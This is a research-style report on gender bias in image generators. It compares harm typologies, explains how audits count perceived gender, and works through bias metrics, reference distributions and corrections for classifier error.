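# Gender bias in image generators: harm typologies and how bias scores relate to real-world harm

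## Image generators, gender bias and what an audit measures

An image generator, which researchers call a text-to-image (T2I) model, produces images from a written prompt. Well-known examples include Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download and run, and the image tools in OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. People use them for advertising, teaching material, games and news illustration. Many prompts name a person or a role without stating a gender, such as "a photo of a doctor". Researchers call these prompts gender-neutral, but almost every resulting image shows someone who looks like a man or a woman, and across many images one of the two tends to dominate.

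Gender bias in this field usually means an uneven split between men and women in images generated from prompts that don't specify gender. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) calls this context-to-gender bias. It separates this from gender-to-context bias, where swapping "woman" for "man" in a prompt changes the objects or the background. Most of the research concerns jobs. Of the 36 papers reviewed in *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), 32 dealt with gender, and 23 of those studied it through occupations.

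Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and a classifier labelled 76.4% of the people in them as men. Even for the ten occupations they class as historically female, such as nurse, librarian and hair stylist, it labelled 57.6% as men. Showing that someone is worse off takes several more steps, because these figures describe only the images.

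### How a prompt becomes an image

In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder converts the prompt into a list of numbers. The generator then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each of several dozen steps (Gupta and Brown used 30), using those numbers to guide the picture towards a match with the prompt. Different starting noise gives a different picture, so the same prompt can produce a woman on one run and a man on the next. Audits therefore need hundreds of images per prompt.

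The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age, clothes or surroundings, but a photorealistic picture has to depict all of them. The model fills in these details from associations it learned in training on enormous numbers of captioned images from the web. The process doesn't use statistics on how many doctors are women, so if the training pictures captioned "doctor" mostly show men, the model will mostly turn the noise it starts from into pictures of men.

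Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation fairly directly in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION-400M is a public collection of captioned web images. They used automatic classifiers to label almost 200 million figures in it, of which about 42% looked like men and 35% like women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For each of a couple of thousand social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they calculated the share of women among the images whose captions used the word. They then had two early versions of Stable Diffusion generate each category 100 times and calculated the share of women in the results. The two shares correlated at 0.80, which means a straight line accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories.

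That is good evidence that learned associations account for most of the bias, but it is still a correlation, since nobody retrained a model on altered data. In addition, the two models were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger collection that Girrbach and colleagues only expect to resemble the one they labelled. The unexplained third or so of the bias could come from indirect links between words, or from training that amplifies a skew already in the data.

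Commercial products add more steps between the prompt and the image. Hammad and Sowah (2025) tested OpenAI's DALL-E in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* and found a skew towards women. They also noticed that OpenAI was changing their prompts before generating the images, which may explain the skew. Later OpenAI systems do more with the prompt. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as part of the same model that handles text, able to draw on everything that model knows. The "thinking mode" described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reasons about a basic prompt, and can search the web, before it produces the final image. Ferreira (2025) argues that when a language model interprets the prompt, its associations between words carry over into the image. The skew in a product therefore comes from the whole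 system, and testing the model alone could overstate or understate it.

Two commercial systems can have opposite gender defaults. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) prompted each system 400 times with each of four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable. Overall, GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image produced 93.7% women. The majority gender in GPT Image 1.5's output also changed with the wording, from 99.2% men for "a human being" to 72.5% women for "someone". These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every generator treats men as the default. Balestri could see only prompts and outputs, so the cause might be the training data, later tuning, hidden rewriting of prompts or some mixture.

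### Perceived gender

An audit counts perceived gender, because the people in these images don't exist and can't be asked their gender. Perceived gender is the gender that a classifier or human annotator assigns to a figure based on its appearance. Wu and colleagues describe the usual ways of getting this label. Some researchers run a gender classifier on the face. Others use a model that compares images with text, and record whether "a photo of a woman" or "a photo of a man" fits the image better. It is also common to ask a model that answers questions about pictures, or to ask human annotators.

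Most of these studies classify people only as men or women. In the survey by Wan and colleagues, 6 of the 36 papers considered other genders. An androgynous figure is therefore counted as a man or a woman, and the results can't show whether a generator ever depicts non-binary people. Adding a third category would be of limited help, because non-binary people don't look any particular way. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to the practice itself in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, which discusses software that tags photographs. Sorting people this way assumes that gender is visible and that there are exactly two genders, and they argue that the software reinforces both beliefs.

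Girrbach and colleagues had two people check 648 of their automatic labels. The classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the human annotators had chosen "unclear". It did so from context, particularly clothing, even when most of the person was out of sight. This matters little for counting people in web photographs, but it matters more in an audit of stereotypes. If a classifier uses suits as a male cue, a generator that tends to put managers in suits will appear to favor drawing men.

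Gupta and Brown checked the classifier much less thoroughly. One of them looked at 50 images and agreed with it on 48. A check of that size is of little use for judging small differences between models, but an error rate anywhere near 2 in 50 couldn't turn an even split into 76% men.

Perceived gender is still a sensible thing to measure for many purposes. Someone who scrolls past a picture of a surgeon also has only the surgeon's appearance to go on. If the concern is what viewers take from images, a label based on appearance is close to the right quantity, provided that the classifier's labels roughly match what viewers perceive. Such a label is a poor basis for any claim about identity.

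### Representational and allocative harm

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative from representational harms, a distinction that later work on harm from machine learning often uses. As restated by Katzman and colleagues, who include Barocas and Wallach, an allocative harm occurs when a system unfairly deprives members of a social group of an important opportunity or resource, typically in employment, finance or housing. A representational harm comes from how a system portrays a group, which can affect what people believe about the group and thereby its standing in society.

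Crawford presented the same distinction in a keynote that December. Gizmodo's report of the talk illustrates allocative harm with a hypothetical bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. Crawford said representational harm can occur "regardless of whether resources are being withheld".

With images, the standard representational example is a search for "doctor" that returns more men than women. A generator that responds to "a photo of a doctor" mostly with men is the same case with synthetic pictures. An allocative example takes more setting up. Wan and colleagues raise the possibility that police might use a generator to help sketch suspects. If the model leans towards one group whenever it draws a criminal, the sketch could steer an investigation towards innocent members of that group and end in false convictions. (The skew they have in mind is in skin colour, but a sketching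 tool that draws men by default would raise a similar worry.)

That example depends on the police because an image generator doesn't hand out jobs or loans. Katzman and colleagues observe that computer vision systems rarely allocate anything. An allocative harm therefore requires someone who uses the image and would have decided differently without it. Crawford's keynote included a similar case from work that Latanya Sweeney published in 2013, in which searches for names that sound Black brought up advertisements for criminal background checks. That association is already a representational harm. It would also lead to an allocative harm if an employer looked up an applicant, saw the advertisement and dropped the application, a possibility Sweeney raised.

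Representational harm seems simpler because it doesn't require an employer or police officer to act, but how simple it is depends on what the harm consists of. If it consists of changed beliefs, an experiment can check whether people think differently after seeing the images. One could also hold that a demeaning picture wrongs the people it depicts whatever its viewers end up believing, in which case no experiment on beliefs could show that the wrong is absent. Katzman and colleagues define representational harm largely in terms of beliefs. Crawford spoke of systems that reinforce the subordination of a group, which fits either view.

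In its broad sense, which dates back to 2017, representational harm covers absence, stereotyping and degradation. Some later typologies separate these and use the term only for under-representation.

### What an audit is

Researchers often use "audit" for any study that counts men and women in a generator's output. ISO 19011:2018, the international guideline for auditing management systems, defines an audit more strictly, as a systematic, independent and documented process of gathering objective evidence and judging it against criteria fixed in advance. Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) apply this definition to image generators in *Context Matters*. The evidence comes from a bias metric, a procedure that turns a set of generated images into a number. The criteria must come from another source, such as an organisation's communication policy, the risk it will accept, or the law.

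Published studies provide much more evidence than criteria. They typically compare the output with a reference distribution, either an even split or the actual workforce, and treat the difference as bias. Even the reference figure can be uncertain. Gupta and Brown needed a workforce figure for "cleaner", but US statistics separate janitors, who are about 29% women, from maids and housekeepers, who are about 89% women. They used a weighted average of 46%. Women appeared in 8–20% of their models' images, which is below all three figures, but the shortfall ranges from 9 to 81 percentage points depending on the model and the figure used. A reference becomes a criterion in the ISO sense only when someone has a reason why the images, in this particular use, should match it.

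Independent audits matter partly because developers publish little about gender bias. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports results in nine policy areas, including sexual content, hate and extremism, for prompts that OpenAI designed to provoke violations. It has no figures on the gender of the people the model draws when a prompt doesn't specify one. Outsiders have to produce that evidence, usually with access only to prompts and images.

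### From an output pattern to a harm

An argument that starts with generated images and ends with a harmed person has five links:

1. The generator's output has a pattern, such as mostly men for "surgeon".
2. A metric turns the pattern into a score.
3. Someone deploys the generator for a purpose, perhaps to illustrate a recruitment page.
4. People see the images, or use them in a decision.
5. Some of those people, or the people they make decisions about, end up worse off.

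The score differs from the rest because the images would have the same effects if nobody measured them. It is included because auditors usually have a score and need some way to infer the rest from it.

The link between a bias score and real-world harm can fail at several points. Users may not get the pattern found in a test, because small changes in wording can greatly affect the results. Across the five phrasings that Gupta and Brown tried, the share of men for a given occupation had an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in the oldest model and 13.3 in the newest. The score itself may also be inaccurate. *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?* (2025) compared seven automatic detectors with manual labels; none captured the actual level of bias, and some overestimated it by up to 26.95%. In deployment, the product may rewrite the prompt, or the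 user may ask for a woman. A skewed picture may never be seen by anyone, and people who do see it may not change their beliefs or decisions.

A reassuring bias score can also accompany a worrying pattern. Across the two systems Balestri tested, 61.5% of the people are women, which looks like a mild skew but doesn't describe either system. A generator could draw women half the time overall and still make every nurse a woman and every surgeon a man.

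For reasons like these, Luna and colleagues do not infer real-world harm from a score alone and treat each harm as a hypothesis about a particular use. The later steps from score to harm are also rarely measured. Their catalogue covers 38 evaluation methods from leading machine-learning and fairness venues between 2023 and 2025, and only one tests whether people change after looking at the images.

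## How typologies classify the harms

To state a harm hypothesis, an auditor needs some idea of which harms are possible. Researchers have drawn up several typologies, or taxonomies, for this purpose, and the main ones sort different things. Katzman and colleagues sort the ways software can portray a social group. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) sorts the adverse consequences of algorithms of every kind. *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models* (Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh, 2023) sorts the risks of image generators and lists the people exposed to each one. Luna and colleagues sort harms by the question an auditor has to answer, and theirs is the only one of the four typologies written specifically for gender bias in image generators.

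The choice of typology affects which harms an auditor looks for and whom the audit treats as the victims. *Back to the Communities* (2025), a study of cultural sensitivity in image generators, adopts the classes from Shelby and colleagues and argues that grouping all harms together as "algorithmic bias" can hide how serious the consequences are and who bears them.

Some researchers, including Luna and colleagues, use the term "representational harm" only for skews in who appears in images, so the term could refer to quite different findings in two audits.

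### Portrayals of groups, and harms of every kind

Katzman and colleagues wrote about image taggers, which attach words to photographs. A generator works in the opposite direction, from words to pictures, but it can reproduce the same associations. They describe four types of representational harm:

- Stereotyping spreads over-generalised beliefs about a group. Some taggers systematically label female doctors as nurses.
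- Demeaning suggests that a group deserves less respect. A tagger that labels a religious group's wedding clothes "costume" trivialises the group's traditions.
- Erasing fails to recognise a group, or the things bound up with its identity. A tagger erases Muslims if it doesn't apply "person" to people wearing hijabs.
- Reifying treats the boundaries of a social group as natural and fixed. Software that sorts faces into men and women does this.

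They count all four as harms to a group's standing rather than to particular people. On this account, the pictures can affect a woman who never sees them by lowering the position of women generally. They also discuss software that denies people the chance to identify themselves, which they treat as a harm to individuals. This harm applies less directly to image generators, since the people in the pictures don't exist, but it could arise when someone uploads a photograph of themselves for editing.

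It would be convenient if each type of harm had its own test. Katzman and colleagues went through five families of tests and found that every family can measure every type. To look for stereotyping, for instance, one could:

- check whether a tagger's vocabulary includes words like "girly"
- compare how often men and women receive job-related tags
- compare how accurately it applies "doctor" to men and to women
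- compare its tags for similar portraits of male and female CEOs
- inspect which parts of a picture the model relies on when it makes a mistake.

Readers can't tell from a test result alone which harm the auditor had in mind. If a generator draws 90% of its surgeons as men, that figure could support a claim of stereotyping or erasure, so the auditor has to say which one and why.

Reducing one harm can also make another worse. Forcing a tagger to use the same mix of tags for every group would weaken stereotypes, but Katzman and colleagues point out that it could deny how group membership shapes people's lives, which is a form of erasure. Similarly, a generator that made every crowd half male would obscure women's role in a women's suffrage march.

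Shelby and colleagues cover much more ground. They reviewed 172 articles and frameworks, most of them from computing research, and grouped the harms they found into five classes:

- Representational harms arise when a system's inputs or outputs reflect unjust beliefs about social groups.
- Allocative harms arise when a system's decisions cost people opportunities or money.
- Quality-of-service harms arise when a system works less well for some groups, who then have to put in extra effort, lose some of the benefit or feel shut out.
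- Interpersonal harms arise when technology damages relations between people or communities, or a person's sense of self and control. Harassment, privacy violations and damage to well-being belong here.
- Societal harms are large-scale effects on information, culture, politics, the economy and the environment.

Shelby and colleagues judged the 14 kinds of representational harm in the literature equivalent to the types that Katzman and colleagues had described for image taggers, so the two typologies largely agree on representational harm. Shelby and colleagues broadened erasure to cover any group that is systematically absent or under-represented, and described it as the extreme end of the skews involved in stereotyping. Drawing few women as surgeons would therefore be stereotyping and drawing none would be erasure, though they gave no percentage separating the two.

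A degrading image can cause harm in two of the typology's classes. Its message about women is a representational harm of the demeaning type. A particular woman's loss of dignity is an interpersonal harm, grouped with emotional distress under diminished health and well-being. This separation is useful for an audit because raters can judge from the picture whether it demeans women, but the auditor has to ask the people concerned whether they experienced a loss of dignity.

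This typology is so broad that much of it (environmental damage, for instance) has little to do with gender bias. It is also limited by its sources, which Shelby and colleagues note are mainly academic and largely reflect Eurocentric worldviews. They also warn that any fixed list can draw attention away from the harms it omits.

### Typologies for image generators

Bird and colleagues list 22 risks in three families: discrimination and exclusion, harmful misuse, and misinformation and disinformation. For each risk, they name the kind of harm and which of six groups are exposed to it: developers, users, regulators, the people who created the training images, the people who appear in those images, and other affected parties.

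Bird and colleagues identify stakeholder groups as well as types of harm, which shows who suffers the harm. For sexual images, these groups include the people in the training data, such as sex workers whose pictures developers used without asking them. An auditor who thinks only about viewers would miss these people. For gender bias, Bird and colleagues list only users and affected parties.

They also label a risk "observed" if researchers have investigated it empirically rather than only anticipated it. Fifteen of the 22 risks, including gender bias, had at least one empirical study behind them. The studies of gender bias that they describe mostly tested the images DALL-E and Stable Diffusion produce, so they are evidence of biased images. That those images leave anyone worse off remained an assumption.

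Luna and colleagues built their typology with audits in mind. They took candidate categories from research on fairness in machine learning and on the wider social harms of AI, including the work of Shelby and colleagues. They then compared these candidates with the gender biases that studies of image generators had documented, and kept a category only if it passed three tests:

1. The academic literature had already established the concept, so that nobody was making up categories ad hoc.
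2. Existing research on gender bias in image generators had observed it.
3. It helped an auditor decide what evidence to collect for a particular use.

Five categories passed.

| Category | Question for the auditor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational harms | Who appears in the images? | Gender-neutral prompts mostly produce one gender |
| Stereotyping harms | How does the generator portray them? | Nurses are women and engineers are men |
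| Dignitary harms | Is the portrayal degrading? | Women appear in sexualised poses more often than men |
| Quality-of-service harms | Does the generator work equally reliably for each gender? | A prompt for a woman doctor produces a nurse |
| Downstream allocative impact | Could the images plausibly influence important judgements, or beliefs that affect opportunities? | A police sketch steers an investigation |

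The typology includes only harms that existing research has observed. This excludes speculative harms, but it also means the typology shares the limitations of that research, such as its reliance on two genders. This may be one reason it has no category for reifying gender or denying self-identification, which both appear in the earlier typologies. The erasure of non-binary people could still count as a representational harm.

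### Why allocative impact depends on deployment

An auditor can look for signs of the other four harms in a set of prompts and images, though whether those signs amount to harm still depends on how the images are used. Downstream allocative impact also requires someone to act on the image. The same image of a male robber could illustrate a crime novel or guide a detective's search. An auditor can't distinguish these uses by testing the image alone, and so has to know who receives it and what decision it might inform.

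Luna and colleagues' category of "allocative impact" is broader than its name suggests. It includes decisions by institutions, but also viewers' implicit gender bias and their beliefs about who belongs in a role, which Katzman and colleagues would treat as representational harm. The research that Luna and colleagues cite as empirical support for the category also concerns beliefs and implicit bias, not lost jobs or other opportunities. An auditor who followed the typology correctly could therefore report "allocative impact" after showing that some images shifted viewers' beliefs, without any evidence that anyone was denied anything. It seems safer to report changed beliefs and lost opportunities separately.

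The boundary between allocative impact and stereotyping is also blurred. In their example audits, Luna and colleagues include allocative impact for police sketches and public communication but not for classroom pictures. Yet they also say that pupils may learn from classroom pictures which jobs "belong" to one gender, which fits their definition of allocative impact. People tend to find such problems when they try to use a typology, and Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their framework in a complete audit.

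### Eleven images under four typologies

Suppose someone prompts an image generator ten times with "a photo of a surgeon", and all ten images show men. They then prompt it once with "a photo of a nurse", and the image shows a woman in a low-cut uniform, posing for the camera. Nobody has published or used the images yet.

| Typology | Ten male surgeons | One sexualised nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Katzman and colleagues | Stereotyping, and arguably erasing, since no woman appears | Demeaning, and arguably stereotyping |
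| Shelby and colleagues | Representational harm, with the same sub-types | Representational harm, plus interpersonal harm if someone suffers a loss of dignity |
| Bird and colleagues | Gender and sexuality bias, in the discrimination family | Sexual images, in the misuse family |
| Luna and colleagues | Representational harm and stereotyping harm | Dignitary harm |

Bird and colleagues place the nurse under misuse, which is odd because the user asked for nothing sexual. This isn't a mistake, since their misuse family includes unintentional misuse and they say that their families overlap. But it could cause trouble in a company where one team handles fairness and another handles sexual content. The fairness team would see only the ten men and the content team only the one revealing picture, so neither would notice that the men are shown as professionals while the woman is sexualized. Katzman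 and colleagues describe the same contrast in image taggers that tend to give men words about their jobs and women words about their looks. They count this as stereotyping even when every tag is correct.

Only Luna and colleagues assign the surgeons to two separate top-level categories, which is a useful distinction. If the generator draws plenty of women as teachers and librarians, the problem is which jobs it gives women, not how few women it draws. The surgeons are one instance of a general shortage of women if it draws men for almost every prompt. An auditor can't tell which case applies from ten pictures of surgeons, and would need to test other occupations.

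The types of harm also differ in how much evidence it takes to show them. One picture can be demeaning, but under-representation only appears across a set of pictures, and even ten may be too few to show it. A generator that drew men and women with equal probability would produce ten men in a row about once in 1,024 attempts, so the ten male surgeons are good evidence against an even split. But a generator that matched a workforce with 25% women would still produce ten men about once in 18 attempts. The one nurse can't show that the generator sexualises women more often than men. None of the prompts stated a gender, so the set can't show whether the generator follows requests for women less faithfully than requests for men.

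### Behaviour, effect or wrong

None of these classifications establishes whether the eleven images have harmed anyone. Researchers disagree about whether the images could be harmful if many people saw them and careful tests detected no change in anyone's beliefs or feelings. An auditor would need to measure different things depending on which view they accept.

*Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (Corvi, Washington and colleagues, 2025) applies speech act theory to text from language models. The theory, which goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, separates the words of an utterance from the act it performs and from its effects in the world. "Can you pass the salt?" is worded as a question, performs the act of requesting, and may have the effect that someone passes the salt. In the paper, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts that a system performs, while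 representational harm is an effect that occurs when an output further entrenches a harmful social hierarchy. This implies that a system could perform one of these acts without causing representational harm.

Their definitions of the acts are more exact than the usual ones:

- A stereotyping act presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from outsiders, and treats the shared trait as a mark of genuine membership. "Women are caring" does this if it implies that an uncaring woman isn't a proper woman.
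- A demeaning act lowers a group by setting it apart, without the implication about genuine membership. Reducing people to a physical attribute counts as demeaning, which is where the nurse would go.
- An erasing act glosses over differences that matter socially, for example by denying that a group exists.

An auditor who accepts this view can work from outputs alone, by training annotators to label them using the definitions. This is possible because Corvi and colleagues hold that entrenchment happens at the moment of output, while changes in beliefs or feelings can happen then or later. However, such an audit never independently checks the effect they care about most. Taken literally, the view also implies that a stereotyping output entrenches a hierarchy even if the user deletes it unread, which is hard to believe.

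The approach would also need to be adapted before it could be applied to the ten surgeon images. Corvi and colleagues restrict it to language and to individual outputs, and say that distributions would require adaptation. A single sentence can state that all surgeons are men, but the stereotype in the images appears only when the ten are taken together, because one picture of a male surgeon makes no claim about surgeons in general and nobody would object to it on its own.

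Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, define representational harm as a change in how people think or feel about a group, possibly their own, that could leave someone worse off. They surveyed existing definitions and found that almost all of them point to observable behaviour, such as derogatory language, which they regard as a symptom of the harm. In their example, an algorithm labels a loan applicant a credit risk but still approves the loan. The applicant gets the money, so there is no allocative harm, but may come to think less of themselves.

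On this view, the ten surgeons are a possible cause of harm. The harm would be, for example, that a girl stops considering surgery as a career, which Chien and Danks would class as a reduction in the options a person considers. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) introduces a separate term, aspirational harm, for cases in which AI undermines people's ability to imagine possible futures, and argues that this harm goes beyond both representational and allocative harm.

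The auditor then has to study people. Chien and Danks suggest starting with existing psychological questionnaires, such as the Decision Regret Scale for narrowed options and the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety. They concede that many would need recalibrating, and that questioning users after every interaction would irritate them and bias their answers. A slight drop in one person's likelihood of applying for a job may not matter much, but the same drop across a group could noticeably change who applies. Because such small effects are hard to detect, a finding of no effect would mean little unless the study had many participants and a comparison group that saw different images.

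An advantage of this view is that evidence could prove a claim of harm wrong. But its definition is incomplete because it covers mental changes that could result in harm without saying what harm is. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, find the same gap in most of the literature. Writers who do define harm usually follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom it is a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Diberardino and colleagues argue that these writers overlook Feinberg's distinction between harming people and wronging them, which means treating them unjustly. A justified layoff harms an employee without wronging them, and some wrongs may not harm anyone.

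A demeaning picture can also be seen as a wrong in itself. A Prindle Institute essay (2024) about a xenophobic AI image objects to stoking fear and hatred, and separately argues that depicting an ethnic group as dangerous treats its members with profound disrespect. The second objection would apply even if the image persuaded nobody.

This fits the nurse better than the surgeons. Each picture of a surgeon is respectful, so the complaint would have to be that leaving women out is itself disrespectful. Katzman and colleagues come close to saying this when they write that erasing a group implies its members aren't worthy of recognition. Even for the nurse, the woman in the picture doesn't exist, so the people wronged are most likely women or nurses as a group. A wrong also requires someone who commits it. Diberardino and colleagues note that an earthquake can't wrong anybody, but people who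 put up shoddy buildings can. By the same reasoning, the wrongdoer would be a developer who released the generator knowing what it draws, or a hospital that put the picture on its website.

An auditor who takes this view needs a judgement of what the picture conveys in its setting, preferably from members of the group it depicts, and a record of who generated and published it and what they knew. The auditor doesn't need to measure viewers' beliefs. Raters can establish that many nurses find the picture degrading, but a higher rate of agreement wouldn't settle the moral question of whether it therefore wrongs them.

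An auditor should decide which of these claims is at stake before running any study, because the same result can affect them very differently. If a large, careful experiment found that the eleven images changed nobody's beliefs or feelings, that would remove most of the case against the surgeons but leave the objection to the nurse about as strong as before.

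## Counting women and men in generated images

Most published metrics for gender bias in image generators count men and women. Luna and colleagues sort the 38 methods in their catalogue into three families, according to how each one gets its evidence:

- Gender prediction metrics label each depicted person as a man or a woman, then calculate a statistic from the labels.
- Embedding similarity metrics skip the labels. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image inside a model, and similar images have similar lists. An auditor can check whether images from a neutral prompt lie closer to images of men or to images of women.
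- Downstream task metrics put the images to some further use, such as running them through a filter for sexual content, and compare the results for men and women.

The catalogue has 28 entries for gender prediction, 3 for embedding similarity (one of which tests associations between gender and concepts such as science) and 7 for downstream tasks. Few of the downstream entries measure effects on people, although the name suggests they would. Two use a detector for sexual content, two check how well images match their prompts, one counts objects, and one compares the images with what users expected. The seventh is the catalogue's only experiment on viewers, and it gives participants a test of implicit bias.

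Of the 28 methods that predict gender, 26 get their labels from software and 2 from human annotators. Four compare the output with real-world proportions. About half measure it against an even split, either directly or by comparing women's share with men's. The catalogue omits medical and communication journals, which have published some careful hand-labelled counts.

### From prompts to a count

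*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (2024) describes the usual procedure: generate portraits from a set of prompts, classify them by perceived gender, and analyse the distribution. The choices made at each step can change the result.

The gender balance of generated images depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men in an early version of Stable Diffusion, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Results can vary this much even between prompts that don't mention a job. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, had human annotators label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion images. Women made up 19% of the faces for "an individual", 23% for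 "one person" and 55% for "a person". When the researchers changed only the phrase and kept the same starting noise, some figures switched gender but kept the same pose.

An auditor also has to decide how many images to generate. For a share near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 images per prompt and about 20 points with 20 images. Gupta and Brown added a small test of OpenAI's GPT-image-1, with 20 images per occupation. Men made up 35% of its nurses, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 56%. Even in their main test, with 100 images for each of 80 combinations of model and occupation, 16 results were too close to 50% to tell which gender dominated. Generating more images reduces this kind of error, but it doesn't help with the choice of wording.

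Some images are hard to label. Seshadri and colleagues kept only images with a single face whose gender the classifier predicted with at least 90% confidence. This filter probably makes the labels more accurate, but the resulting share describes only figures that clearly look like men or women.

### From shares to a score

The commonest summary statistic is probably mean absolute deviation, or MAD. *DALL-Eval* (2022) defines it as

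$$\text{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - \bar{p}|$$

where $N$ is the number of categories, $p_i$ is the share of images in category $i$, and $\bar{p}$ is the share each category would have in an even split. If 75% of the images show men and 25% show women, both shares are 0.25 away from 0.5, so the MAD is 0.25. An even split scores 0, and a generator that draws only one gender scores 0.5.

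Total variation distance compares the output $p$ with any reference distribution $q$:

$$\text{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |p_i - q_i|$$

The score is the smallest fraction of the images that would have to change category for the output to match the reference. A generator that produces 75% men and 25% women scores 0.15 against a workforce that is 60% men.

With only two categories, these formulas both equal the gap between women's share of the images and women's share in the reference. They give different values once an auditor adds a third category. For example, a generator that draws men and women equally often and nobody else would have a MAD of 0.22 and a total variation distance of 0.33 from an even three-way split.

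Scores from different studies are often not comparable, even when the images are. For the 75/25 generator, subtracting women's share from men's gives 50 points, while MAD gives 0.25. *TIBET* (2023), which compares images from a prompt with images from altered versions of it, divides its deviation by the largest possible value and takes the square root. Doing the same to the MAD score of 0.25 would give 0.71. On the main scale in *BiasIG* (2026), a higher score means less bias.

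A bias score also depends on whether the auditor averages before or after taking the deviation from an even split. In Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5, the overall share of men is 70.6%, about 21 points from an even split. The deviations for the individual phrases average about 32 points, because the mostly female results for "someone" no longer cancel out the mostly male results for the other three phrases. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* takes the deviation for each prompt first and then averages, which seems like the better default. However, absolute values hide the direction of the skew, so a reader also needs the share of men for each prompt.

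### Which reference?

The choice of reference can reverse a ranking of generators. For *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership*, Gisselbaek, Berger-Estilita and colleagues (2025) generated 1,200 faces of hospital executives in October 2024, 100 with each of three generators for each of four roles. Two people labelled every image and disagreed about gender only once, so labelling error hardly matters. The comparison figures come from an earlier study of 4,397 US hospitals.

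| Share of men | Chief executive | Chief financial officer | Chief medical officer | Chief nursing officer | Average gap from 50/50 | Average gap from real hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46% | 38.5 points | 28 points |
| Midjourney 6.0 | 96% | 84% | 91% | 7% | 41 points | 12 points |
| Imagen 3 | 68% | 42% | 53% | 38% | 10 points | 22 points |
| Real hospitals | 73.2% | 65.2% | 85.7% | 9.4% | 29 points | 0 |

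Gisselbaek and colleagues report the percentages, and the last two columns are calculated from them, giving each role equal weight. Newer versions have replaced all three models, so the table is useful mainly for illustrating the method.

Midjourney's images had the largest average gap from an even split of women and men, and the smallest from the actual split in US hospitals. It drew nursing chiefs as women and the other executives as men, which is a stereotype but also roughly matches US hospitals. DALL-E drew nursing chiefs as men 46% of the time, which was its closest result to an even split and its furthest from real hospitals.

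Chance could explain the small difference between Midjourney and DALL-E in the 50/50 column, but Midjourney's lead over Imagen in the last column is too large to be due to chance.

The choice of baseline also affects the result when Gupta and Brown compare versions of Stable Diffusion. The average deviation from 50/50 barely changed, from 28.9 points in version 1.5 to 29.1 in version 3 Medium. But women's average shortfall measured against the US workforce fell from 27.1 points to 20.4.

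For example, one of the older models drew 80% of its pilots as men, and 3 Medium drew 98%. 3 Medium's share is much further from an even split, but slightly closer to the real share of men among pilots, 91%.

None of these references is correct for every purpose. Workforce figures suit images that viewers expect to be accurate, such as an illustration for a news story about who runs hospitals. But they also reflect any discrimination that shaped the workforce, and they describe one country at one time. An even split makes more sense for images meant to encourage people to join a field, such as those on a recruitment page for software developers. If an even split were the reference everywhere, an accurate depiction of US hospitals would be scored as 29 points biased.

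An even split isn't always a sensible reference. *BAFIS* (2026) tests occupational prompts in English and German, and some of the German prompts use the feminine form of a job title. A user who types one of these has asked for a woman, so the study leaves them out of its MAD scores.

### When the labels are wrong

A classifier that makes few mistakes can still distort a share, particularly when one gender is rare. Two error rates matter. Sensitivity is the proportion of women that the classifier labels as women, and specificity is the proportion of men that it labels as men. If the true share of women is $p$, then

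$$\text{labelled share} = p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p) \times (1-\text{specificity})$$

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 labels 14% of the images as women. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{0.14 - 0.05}{0.90 - 0.05} \approx 0.106$$

so the true share is about 10.6%. In 1,000 images there would be about 106 women, of whom the classifier finds 95. It also labels about 45 of the 894 men as women. Roughly a third of the "women" in the count are therefore men, and the generator looks less skewed than it is.

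The same classifier would do little damage to a balanced set. If half the people were women, it would report 47.5%.

Teo and colleagues built a correction of this kind and checked it against hand labels. They used a classifier that was about 98.7% accurate on average. For "an individual", the classifier's raw figure was 20.3% women, the hand-labelled figure was 18.6%, and the corrected figure was 18.7%. The raw figure was off by under two points, which is too little to change the conclusion that the model favours men.

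The results for StyleGAN2, a face generator that doesn't use prompts, are more worrying. Hand labels classed 64.2% of its faces as women. The weakest of four classifiers, with an average accuracy of 86%, gave a figure of 53.2%, which would look nearly balanced. The correction raised that figure to 63.6%.

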